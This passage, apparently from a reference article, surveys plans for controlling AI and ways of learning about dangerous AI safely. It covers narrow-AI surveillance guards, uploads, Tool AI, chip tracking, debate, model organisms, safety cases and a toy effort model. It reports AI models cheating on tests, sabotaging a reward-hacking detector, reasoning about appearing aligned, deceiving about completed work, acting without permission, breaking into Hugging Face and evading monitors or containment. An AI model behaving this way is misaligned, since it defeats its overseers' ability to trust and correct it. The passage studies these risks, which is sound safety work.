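| Many AIs: a network of AIs polices itself | Any AI that starts to outgrow the rest | Building many strong AIs that can settle conflicts peacefully |
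| Humans inside AI: people merge with AI or become part of it | A more powerful AI that no longer needs its human parts | Brain scanning, implants or models of the human mind |

Turchin and colleagues reject the first group. They think a ban would be unethical, because it would give up the benefits of AI, and ineffective, because the pressure to build AI is too strong. But the first group is the only one whose research is far removed from strong AI.

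They also describe four possible strengths of Nanny. The weakest is a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own that enforces a ban on self-improving systems. A stronger version gets its power mainly from an enormous store of knowledge, and another is a police force of many narrow AIs, each good at a limited range of tasks. The strongest is Goertzel's version. They hope that a weaker Nanny might follow a "Goldilocks' path", strong enough to control AI research but weak enough for us to control. They don't show that this path exists, and any system strong enough to control the research might be too strong for people to control.

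### A guard made of narrow AI

In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin considers how to build a guard that isn't superintelligent. He thinks the most realistic near-term option is a group of people with narrow AI tools, probably inside an intelligence agency such as America's National Security Agency. The tools would search huge datasets for people building forbidden AI, and the agency would stop them.

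The research for this guard is mostly in data analysis, surveillance and planning. Governments and companies already do a lot of it for other reasons, and none of it requires an AI that could escape and take over. So a narrow guard, if it works, avoids the need for dangerous prototypes.

The main difficulty for a surveillance agency is authority, because it can't police other countries' laboratories unless those countries agree or somebody forces them to. Turchin expects that the agency would probably gain global power through illegal covert operations, including false-flag attacks and terrorism, and he considers this route less moral than the alternative he prefers. Turchin and colleagues mention that a narrow AI for planning nuclear war might let a superpower strike with little risk of retaliation, but such a strike would itself be one of the catastrophes the controlling AI was supposed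 to prevent.

Turchin and colleagues also suggest the gentler method of selling cheap "robotic brains" with limited abilities and built-in safety measures. If these did nearly everything customers wanted, fewer people would have a commercial reason to build anything stronger, and the guard would have fewer projects to look for. But the people the guard most needs to catch are those who want superintelligence for power, and they would still want it.

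### A guard copied from a person

Turchin prefers an upload, a copy of a particular person's mind that runs on a computer. The upload would help run most of the world's computers and look for forbidden AI and other threats. It has the advantage of starting out with human values and common sense, so its makers don't have to specify either.

He also argues that an upload couldn't easily improve itself, because it would have to understand perhaps a million gigabytes of its own tangled code with only a human's working memory. He guesses that running it 1,000 times faster would improve its performance only by a factor of about the logarithm of 1,000, which is between three and ten, depending on the base. This seems too reassuring. At that speed the upload could do a year's thinking in less than nine hours, and many copies could work together, so it might outwit a government even if it were no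 cleverer than the officials.

Human values don't guarantee good behaviour either, and Turchin acknowledges that Hitler was human. He would look for a selfless volunteer, trained in moral philosophy and AI safety, who would agree to die to have their brain scanned. He knows of nobody suitable, and warns that a person who looked ideal might be a psychopath. Narrow AI would then record the upload's thoughts, regulate its emotions, reward useful behaviour and check for mental illness. But whoever ran those controls would have a lot of power over the guard, and the more they adjusted its mind, the less they could rely on it being an ordinary human mind.

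The research has a dual-use problem, because what scientists learn from copying a brain could help others build a brain-like AI without human values. Turchin replies that the success of neural networks has already brought most of this danger, so a little more progress in the same direction matters less. That may be right about general principles, but a working copy of a human mind would still be an enormous step.

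Simulating a human brain is also a distant prospect. Scientists have long had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of a tiny worm, yet they have struggled to reproduce its behaviour on a computer. Turchin therefore considers the shortcut of training an AI on human behaviour until it acts like a person. He concedes that a simple and effective model of the brain would itself be the kind of AI he wants to prevent. Imitating people also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Language models learn from human writing, and OpenAI's agents still conspired to cheat on a test.

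Even the real upload would need somebody to hold back other AI until it was ready. Turchin suggests either speeding up brain scanning or slowing competing AI with an AI police force, so the upload might need another controlling AI to protect its development.

### Tools instead of a guard

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) would rather prevent dangerous AI without building a controlling AI. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). He wants to keep people from building systems that have all three at a high level, and to encourage "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of them or stays under guaranteed human control. AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go better than any human but can't do anything else.

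Aguirre would limit an AI's computation, starting with a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> basic operations in total and 10<sup>20</sup> per second. Developers of systems that combined the three properties would also be liable for any harm, even if they weren't at fault. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could be exempt from the stricter rules. The authorities would therefore have to detect both large amounts of computing and dangerous combinations of abilities. The research would go into useful tools, security features for chips, and mathematical proofs that, for instance, a human can always shut a system down.

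Aguirre is wary of building a system first and then deciding whether it is too dangerous, because by then its makers have spent a lot of money on it and want to use it, and other people want to steal it. This is also a good argument against building prototypes.

The three properties are hard to keep separate. Aguirre concedes in a note that pushing one of them very hard tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable AI may be easy to make autonomous. For example, if a system only answers questions but answers them very well, someone can write a short program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and then does it. The system and the program together are an agent. Companies also want agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face already had a good deal of all three properties.

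### Finding a hidden AI project

Suppose a company breaks a ban on very large training runs by training an AI in a data centre that it claims to use for weather forecasting. The authorities have to know where the chips are, notice that something is wrong, work out what the company is doing, and stop it. The table shows who or what could do each task.

| Task | People and institutions without AI | Today's narrow systems | General intelligence |
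|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Record sales and inspect sites | Find gaps in the records | Hardly needed |
| Reading signals | Follow up tips from staff | Search power use, purchases and satellite images for oddities | Useful against new ways of hiding |
| Judging intent | Not applicable, since people do it by using general intelligence | Compare a computer's activity with known patterns | Needed; human inspectors can supply it if there are few suspects |
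| Intervening | Fine, sanction, seize or attack | Shut down chips automatically | Needed if a capable AI is already resisting |

Tracking AI chips is the easiest part. Aguirre explained in 2025 how each chip could sign messages with its own secret key. A checking station would send the chip a message and time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, and several stations could narrow down its position. Chips could also block connections to unapproved chips, or stop after a licensed amount of computation. This would require cooperation from a handful of manufacturers, perhaps under a treaty, but it wouldn't require a clever AI. It wouldn't catch older chips without these features, or chips from a secret factory. Turchin and colleagues warned in 2019 that the world might already have enough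 computers to create advanced AI.

Signals are harder, because innocent sites can look suspicious too. Chips may be just as busy and use just as much electricity when forecasting the weather as when training a forbidden AI. Suppose one of 5,000 large computing sites is breaking the rules. A program that catches 99 per cent of offenders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sites will probably catch the offender, but it will also flag about 50 innocent sites.

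So someone has to visit the suspected sites, read their code and question their staff. Human inspectors can do this at 50 sites, but not at 50,000. The same detection program would raise that many false alarms if forbidden training needed so little equipment that five million sites had to be watched. The inspectors would then need an AI that could understand unfamiliar research and recognise a clever lie, and such an AI would no longer be narrow.

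Whether the authorities can stop the company also depends on when they find it. While the forbidden AI is still in training, they can withdraw the licences for its chips or send the police. Once the AI works, it may have copied itself elsewhere or be helping the company hide, and the controlling AI then has to counter it as well as its makers.

### How strong does the guard have to be?

A weak controlling AI can therefore work if it looks for the equipment and people needed to build a dangerous AI, and stops the project before that AI is finished. Similarly, a customs officer can intercept uranium without being able to design a bomb. This approach works best while dangerous AI requires enormous numbers of chips and a long time to train.

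That advantage may not last. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computation needed for the same performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If this also applied to the most capable AI, a system that needed 10<sup>27</sup> operations today would need about 10<sup>25</sup> in five years, which is roughly the level at which he would start requiring developers to report their computation. The guard would then have to watch far more people more closely, or get much better at judging what they were doing.

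A guard may also have to succeed every time. If it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64 per cent. Turchin and colleagues hope that a network of AIs could overpower a single rogue AI, but they concede that the rogue might kill everybody with a virus or a huge nuclear bomb before the network could respond.

Making the guard stronger helps with all this but brings back the alignment problem. In one respect, a strong guard is more dangerous than the AI it guards against. The makers of Goertzel's Nanny would deliberately connect it to surveillance systems and robots, whereas an escaped AI would have to gain access to them.

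The trade-off is a little less strict than this suggests, because a guard can have advantages other than intelligence. A weak guard could have legal backing, access to every chip and years of warning, while its opponent had to work in secret. These advantages might be enough for a while, and they might let people manage with a guard that is safe to test. But the guard would have to keep them for as long as dangerous AI remained possible, or until somebody developed something better. Goertzel's plan has this problem after 200 years, when the Nanny must hand over to a more intelligent AI, which somebody will have to develop even though the Nanny's job includes preventing such development.

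## How much can be learned without building a dangerous prototype?

A weak controlling AI might keep order for a while, but anyone who eventually wants a strong one has to find out how it would behave. Some ways of finding out are much safer than others. The table lists them roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of knowledge | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theory | What is true of every system that fits certain assumptions, however strong | Whether a real system fits them |
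| Study of existing models | How real systems behave now | Whether stronger systems will behave the same way |
| "Model organisms", small models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault | That a fault is possible, and whether a remedy works on it | How often the fault arises by accident |
| Training at the frontier | How the newest system differs from the last one | How the next one will differ |
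| Trial of a system that could take over | Whether it takes over when it can | How long its good behaviour will last |

Testing a system that could take over would give the most direct answer, but if the test went badly, nobody might be able to correct the result. The case for running such a test depends on how much safer methods leave unknown.

### What theory can tell us

We can use mathematics to study systems that nobody has built. For example, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise an AI cleverer than its judge. Two copies of the AI argue for opposite answers, and a human decides which won. A liar must eventually defend some small false step, and the judge only has to check that step. In an idealised version, a judge who could otherwise check only short proofs (problems in the class NP) can settle any problem in PSPACE,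 a class mathematicians believe is much larger.

Experiments with human debaters then showed that a dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many pieces that neither side can find the faulty one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras changed the rules and proved that an honest debater can still win, provided that the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in how likely each piece is to be true. Neither the experiments nor the proof required a dangerous AI. But the proof doesn't establish that real arguments meet its condition, or that training would produce an AI that debates as the proof assumes.

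Irving later became chief scientist of AISI and has since co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that works on such theory. He told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that experiments on today's models can only study systems weaker than a superintelligence, whereas a mathematical model can include the problems that arise above human level. He doesn't expect a complete proof of safety. He thinks a more likely result is a finding that one family of training methods overcomes a certain obstacle and another doesn't, so companies would know which to abandon. Finding a fundamental flaw in a favourite method might also be a good reason to slow down.

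### Real models and planted faults

Existing models are useful to study because they are real and often surprise the people who made them. Irving told Reed about Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. Its makers had trained it to answer factual questions and avoid racist remarks, and it did both fairly well. Then they taught it to write poetry. It still answered questions inoffensively, but it readily wrote horrible racist poems.

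Sparrow's makers could notice the problem and retrain the model. The makers of a controlling AI would have more trouble doing this, because the new situation for their AI would be having power over them.

Researchers who want to study a fault before it appears by itself can plant it in a small model. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did something close to this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). "Reward hacking" means getting a high score in training by cheating, for example by making a program report that it passed a test it never ran.

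Researchers first gave a model documents describing reward hacking, which means cheating to earn a reward without doing the task as intended. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, on real programming tasks that had been used to train Claude and that they knew were easy to cheat on. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point, it also began to misbehave in ways they had not rewarded. When they asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program in 12 per cent of attempts. When they asked about its goals, half of its answers involved private reasoning about how to appear aligned.

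Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation but left much of the misbehaviour in its programming work. The researchers got better results by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, presumably because it no longer learned to think of itself as an AI that breaks rules.

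The result carries over to production models better than most, since the tasks were real and Anthropic began using the remedy in its commercial training. It doesn't show how often the fault arises by accident, because the researchers chose the tasks and supplied the tricks. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about scale. Models trained on bad medical, financial and sporting advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared in models ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. That range makes a fluke unlikely, but even the largest model was much weaker than the leading systems of its day.

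### The first test that counts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, think that no amount of evidence from weak systems settles the matter. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) goes roughly as follows:

1. People have to develop and test their alignment methods on AIs too weak to kill everyone.
2. The methods then have to work on an AI strong enough to do so.
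3. The strong AI will differ from the weak ones in ways that nobody has fully foreseen, if only because it has a real chance of taking over.
4. If the methods fail on the strong AI, nobody will be left to improve them.

No matter how many experiments researchers run beforehand, we may not survive the first real test of a controlling AI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but some faults show up only in space, where nobody can reach the probe to repair it. Engineers lose probes this way even though they understand rockets far better than anyone understands AI.

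Researchers could offer an AI fake chances to take over and see what it does. *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*, an old essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends such traps. Suppose an AI turns down 1,000 of them. If real opportunities looked exactly like the fake ones, we could be 95 per cent confident that it would accept fewer than about 3 in 1,000. That wouldn't be good enough for an AI guard that had 10,000 real opportunities. An AI capable of taking over may also be able to tell which opportunities are real. One that can't tell is easier to test but less like the AI we're worried about.

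Christiano answered an earlier version of the argument in his 2022 essay *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that they can't learn much from experiments and failures before it. These claims are easy to confuse, and the gradualist case depends on distinguishing them. If each generation of AI is only slightly stronger than the one before, most of what people learn about one generation will still be true of the next. The first system that could take over would then resemble a system that people had already studied for months.

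Anthropic uses a version of this case to explain why it builds frontier models. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argued that some serious dangers may appear only in systems near human ability, and that people can't try some safety methods on weak models. For example, a model that can't understand a written principle can't use one to judge another model's answers. Anthropic also wanted to see how well its methods worked as models grew. It conceded that working at the frontier might speed up dangerous progress. The company earns its money from these models, which gives it a reason to find the argument convincing but doesn't make the argument wrong. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks in 2026, which shows that it can work at the frontier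 more slowly.

Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, has long been hopeful about this. Irving told Reed that he and Amodei sketched their disagreement on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. As Irving remembers it, Amodei thought that if you train a model on a lot of good behaviour, that behaviour will carry over when you make the model bigger. Irving expects a phase change somewhere above human level, and there are no data yet from beyond that point. He accepts that better models generalise better, but he doesn't want to rely on it as heavily as the companies do. If a capability experiment fails, the developers get a weak model and try again, but they might not be able to recover from a bad enough alignment failure.

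The events of 2026 give both sides some support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model that could work on a problem for a long time, and how the model failed in new ways that the tests before release had missed. The company withdrew the model, built new tests from the failures, improved the monitoring and then restored limited access, which is how gradualism is supposed to work. But the company learned of the failures only by letting people use the model, and it published this account on 20 July, the day before it announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

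Later generations don't always behave better, either. In September OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, the blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to continue without permission. The tests caught the problem, which supports the gradualists' case. But GPT-6 Astra had been released less than a month earlier, and people can't learn much from one generation if the next arrives before they have finished studying it.

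The LessWrong essay predicts that the first human-level AI will be more like the Chicago Pile, the first nuclear reactor, than like the first atomic bomb. The comparison is good but less comforting than the essay suggests. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the pile in layers of graphite and uranium. By counting neutrons as it grew, they could predict in advance which layer would make the chain reaction sustain itself. AI developers can plot many trends in capability, but nobody has one that predicts whether an AI will seize power once it can.

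Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there will be a first critical test if people build dangerous AI systems, but their argument doesn't establish that we would fail it. Whether we would fail depends on how different the first dangerous system is from the last safe one, and developers can reduce that difference by taking smaller steps and spending longer on each.

### Three designs that might avoid the hazard

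Some researchers would rather design AI so that even a very capable system couldn't take over.

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) considers a situation in which AI can already improve AI, nobody understands what goes on inside it, and people are going to use it anyway. Drexler suggests telling the AI to produce the smallest system that can still learn anything, with size measured by minimum description length (MDL). The smallest learner would leave out facts about the world, because they take up space and somebody can teach them later. A newborn baby, for example, can learn Chinese without already knowing a word of it. The smallest learner would also leave out detailed plans for taking over the world, because they too contain a lot of facts.

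The developers would then teach each copy a single speciality, such as proving theorems or designing aircraft, and keep records of everything it had read. They could restart a copy from the same saved state for every task, so that it never accumulated knowledge about its users. For broad tasks, they would connect several specialists. In Drexler's example, one talks to a human engineer, others produce and test designs, and another catalogues the good ones.

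In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested something like the control of knowledge by removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models stayed ignorant even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. But they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in their input. Leaving out one subject is also much easier than leaving out nearly all of them, because today's leading models get much of their ability from training on a wide range of subjects.

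Drexler admits that his techniques "cannot ensure safety", because people could connect harmless specialists into something dangerous. A worse problem for anyone who wants to avoid prototypes is that his method starts with an AI that can already improve AI without limit. He assumes that this ability arrives before dangerous agency, or that developers could go back to an earlier saved version and distil it along the way. If neither is true, developers would have to build an unsafe system before they could make the safe one.

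The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to avoid agency from the start by building a "Scientist AI" that has no goals in the world. He and his colleagues propose it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and he founded the non-profit LawZero that year to develop it. One part of the system produces theories that might explain the data. Another part answers questions by weighing all the plausible theories, and gives probabilities instead of confident guesses. The system could help scientists, or it could check an ordinary AI agent's actions before they are carried out and block any that were too likely to do harm.

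An earlier paper from Bengio's group, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), contains some of the mathematics. Nobody knows which theory is correct, so the guard estimates the probability of harm using the most pessimistic theory that still fits the data reasonably well. Under certain assumptions about the data, the true probability is then very unlikely to be higher than the estimate. The group tried this on a toy problem in which some choices cause an explosion. Because its estimates are pessimistic, the guard also blocks some harmless actions. This is still far from a guard that can judge what a superintelligence is doing, and published work on the Scientist AI has consisted mostly of designs and theory.

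The main objection, which also applies to Aguirre's Tool AI, is that someone could easily turn a good enough question-answering system into an agent. Even if Bengio promised not to do this, someone who stole the system could. The system may also have some agency already, because to answer a hard question well it has to choose which lines of thought to pursue. Still, if the design worked, it would be very useful for research on a controlling AI, since researchers could question an extremely knowledgeable system that had no goals.

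Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's research agency ARIA, relies on proof. Its founding director, David Dalrymple, set out the approach with Bengio and others in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). People write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what must not happen there. A powerful AI then proposes a plan, together with a proof that the plan meets the specification, or at least that the chance of breaking it is below some limit. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a simple program can do it and nobody has to trust the AI. Much of the programme's early work went into mathematical languages for such models and software to check the proofs. Intended uses include balancing an electricity grid.

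The usual objection to safety proofs is that they rely on a model of the world, which can leave out something important. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, did exactly what its specification required, but the proof didn't cover how long operations took. In 2018 researchers showed that most modern processors could leak secrets through such timing. The proof was still correct, but it assumed a simpler machine than the ones people used. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. A commenter on the LessWrong essay said more bluntly that "provably safe" designs typically aren't.

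This objection is stronger for a controlling AI than for an electricity grid. Engineers can model a grid well, but a controlling AI has to deal with people who lie to it and with institutions, such as defence ministries, that nobody has modelled mathematically. Proof might be most useful for verifying parts of a weak guard, such as the security features of chips, and least useful for verifying the judgement of a strong one.

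### A safety case for a system that doesn't exist yet

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would amount to safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that in older industries a safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls such rigour an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI is harder than aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

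Under the proposal's technical measures, developers try to avoid rewarding bad behaviour in training, contain the model, and monitor what it does. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should check whether models recognise that they are being tested, and that an urgent alert should be able to pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of the model. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the management side. Someone looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

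Most of this concerns the laboratory, which can check its own security before it trains anything. Evidence about the model is harder to get, but some is available before training ends. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already learned to predict text, and developers save copies during training, so they can study a copy before deciding whether to train it further. They can also run smaller experiments. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller ones. This is the gradualist argument again, and the safety case is only as strong as the extrapolation from the smaller runs to the largest one.

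Outside assessors now have a list of claims to test. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi sets out the four that Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI, will examine inside OpenAI:

- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not provoke subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

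The first three claims are about models that already exist. The claim about detection is the most useful for a future model, but it may also be the first to stop being true as models improve. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

A safety case can combine several imperfect safeguards. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is badly misaligned, a 5 per cent chance that the monitors miss it, and a 2 per cent chance that it can break out. If these are independent, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. But a model clever enough to fool the monitors may also be clever enough to break out. If any model that fools the monitors can also break out, the chance rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 200. In 2015 Drexler asked which safeguards are independent and which fail for the same reason. Nobody can measure this independence for a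 model that doesn't exist, and the model's capability is the most likely reason for the safeguards to fail together.

OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains what it relies on in the meantime. The company can't yet fully trust alignment to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment. This is a sensible test, although the strongest existing model is presumably weaker than the one in training. Thezvi thinks even OpenAI's complete list of guidelines wouldn't be enough for a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, though he would still like the company to follow it.

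OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since suggested that every company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross each of a series of capability thresholds. InfoCom reports that they would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores, and that the scores don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman also think that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if it went far beyond what people can understand. If so, good evidence of alignment wouldn't be enough to show that a superintelligence was safe.

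### The comparison with virology

Virologists have argued for years about research that creates the hazard it studies. In gain-of-function research, they give a virus new abilities to learn how it might acquire them in nature. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands altered the H5N1 bird flu virus and passed it from ferret to ferret ten times, until it could spread between them through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team got a similar result with a hybrid virus. Some scientists had doubted that H5N1 could spread this way among mammals, and years of watching wild viruses hadn't settled the question. The experiments showed that it could, but only by making the kind of virus that people feared.

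Experts disagreed about the risk. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, an infection that spread to other people should happen less than once in 33 billion years. These estimates differ by a factor of millions, even though virologists have long records of laboratory accidents. The risk from an AI prototype would be harder to estimate, because there are no such records and the prototype, unlike a virus, might look for weaknesses in its containment.

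Flu researchers agreed to a voluntary pause in 2012 that lasted about a year. The American government stopped funding some of the work from 2014 to 2017, and then reviewed risky proposals one by one. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. Officials had 120 days to write the policy and missed the deadline. Trump also asked for a plan to deal with research that the government doesn't fund, where American rules have always been weakest. Nearly all frontier AI training is also done without government funding.

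## How can one tell whether a piece of research helps more than it harms?

It makes sense to judge a piece of research by how much safety it adds relative to how much capability it adds. Almost anything that helps people understand or direct an AI can also help them build a stronger one, so a ban on all safety research with this side effect would stop most of the work that a controlling AI requires. But if funders allowed everything with some safety benefit, an AI company could justify nearly all of its research.

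Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, compare how much research improves safety with how much it improves capabilities. They call this the safety-capabilities ratio. They imagine a researcher trying to improve a model's score on a safety test. She could raise that score alone or make the whole model more capable, which would often raise it too. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes but can do more harm, so the overall effect on safety is unclear.

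One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples is anomaly detection, or noticing when a system meets or does something unusual. More accurate image-recognition models also tend to be better at this, but researchers can improve detection without making the models much more accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how every new method affects both safety and capability, and that the more cautious ones avoid capability gains altogether.

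The stricter advice doesn't fit well with a plan to build prototypes. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that some safety problems require more capable systems. They answer that existing models offer plenty of neglected work, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build stronger ones. That was reasonable advice for an individual researcher in 2022, when many companies were building stronger models anyway. It wouldn't help if those companies had been stopped and researchers still needed to learn from a prototype.

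### A simple model

A ratio doesn't account for how much work gets done or how fast everyone else is progressing. The model below includes both. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that making a controlling AI safe takes *S* units of work, and catastrophe becomes possible once capability has risen by *C* units. Outsiders add *r* units of capability a year. A safety project puts in *x* units of effort a year, and each unit of effort completes *a* units of the safety work and adds *b* units of capability.

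The project finishes its safety work after *S*/(*ax*) years. Capability rises by *r* + *bx* a year, so catastrophe becomes possible after *C*/(*r* + *bx*) years. Safety comes first if it takes less time, which works out as:

*x*(*aC* − *bS*) > *rS*

If *S* and *C* are both 100 and *r* is 10, then without the project catastrophe becomes possible after ten years. With these values, *x* must exceed about 16.7 if *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the bracket is zero and no amount of effort is enough.

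| *a* | *b* | Effort per year (*x*) | Safety work finished after | Catastrophe possible after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 0 | Never | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 | 12.5 years | 8.3 years |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 16.7 | 7.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 50 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 4 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.40 years | 0.38 years |

A small project with a good ratio can still do harm. With an effort of 10, it makes catastrophe possible 20 months sooner, when a third of the safety work is still unfinished. Whether the project does more harm than good depends on how much protection the finished two-thirds provides.

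A single researcher doesn't have to supply all the effort. One more piece of work improves the balance if *a*/*b* is greater than *S*/*C*, because it then completes a larger fraction of the remaining safety work than of the remaining capability progress that would lead to catastrophe. In the example, the ratio has to be above 1, but this threshold changes as the work proceeds. If outsiders advance quickly, so that only 40 units of capability remain and 80 units of safety work are still to do, the ratio has to be above 2. Research that was worth doing a few years earlier might then do more harm than good.

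### Work that has to wait for a prototype

In the model so far, people can do safety work at any time. But some of that work may have to wait for the prototype window, the range of capability in which a system is strong enough for researchers to learn what they need from it and still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose that *P* units of the safety work are possible only in the last *W* units of capability before *C*, and that the project has finished everything else by then. The window lasts *W*/(*r* + *bx*) years, and the remaining work takes *P*/(*ax*) years. The project finishes in time only if:

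*x*(*aW* − *bP*) > *rP*

With *P* = 40, *W* = 20 and the better of the two ratios, *x* must exceed 50, three times what was enough before. At *x* = 16.7, the project would finish only half of the remaining work before the window closed. With *W* = 10, no value of *x* is enough, because doing 40 units of safety work takes 50 units of effort in total, which also add 10 units of capability and so use up the whole window.

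*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point, using a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation.

Stopping the outsiders makes *r* zero, so the project has no deadline. But to finish inside the window, it still needs *a*/*b* to be greater than *P*/*W*, which is 2 for the wider window and 4 for the narrower one. The project's ratio is exactly 4, so even with the outsiders stopped, it would use up the narrower window just as it finished.

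It can avoid this by studying a prototype without making it more capable. Then *b* is zero as well, and the window stays open for as long as the work takes. This would help even if outsiders kept advancing at 10 units a year. An effort of 25 would then be enough for the wider window, and 50 for the narrower one, which was hopeless before.

A prototype is still dangerous after it stops improving. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates the danger of having a model of a given strength, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one. Stopping progress removes only the danger of training, but the danger of having the model shrinks as safety research continues. In Gan's calculations, a year of ordinary safety research reduces all later danger to about 36 per cent of what it would have been, and the next year reduces it again, with no point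 at which safety is complete. That is probably more realistic than assuming safety takes a fixed amount of work *S*, although Gan chose the numbers to fit a scenario and did not estimate them from data.

### What the simple model leaves out

Nobody knows *C*. If it might be 50 instead of 100, a project would need an effort of 50 instead of 16.7 to be safe in either case. Uncertainty about where the window ends is worse, because a project may learn too little if it stops too early and may cause the catastrophe if it stops too late.

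The model also assumes that everyone contributes to and draws on the same capabilities, whereas real projects can keep secrets. A safety result does little good if the developers closest to causing a disaster ignore it, so its value depends on who receives it as well as on its content.

Some results are useful only in combination. Ten papers might each add nothing to capability until an eleventh shows how to combine them. Someone who judged each paper separately would approve the first ten and blame only the eleventh. Safety results can work the same way. A reliable test for deception is much more useful if people also know how to fix a model that fails it.

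Finally, *r* depends partly on the project itself. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind the leader initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's advances. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because there would be less and less left to copy. The 81 per cent follows from Gan's assumptions, but it seems right that followers get some of their progress from the leader. If the safety project is also the leading developer, some of what looks like outside progress comes from the project's own advances.

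### Can anyone measure the ratio?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, so *a* is unknown. Most estimates of *b* are impressions too.

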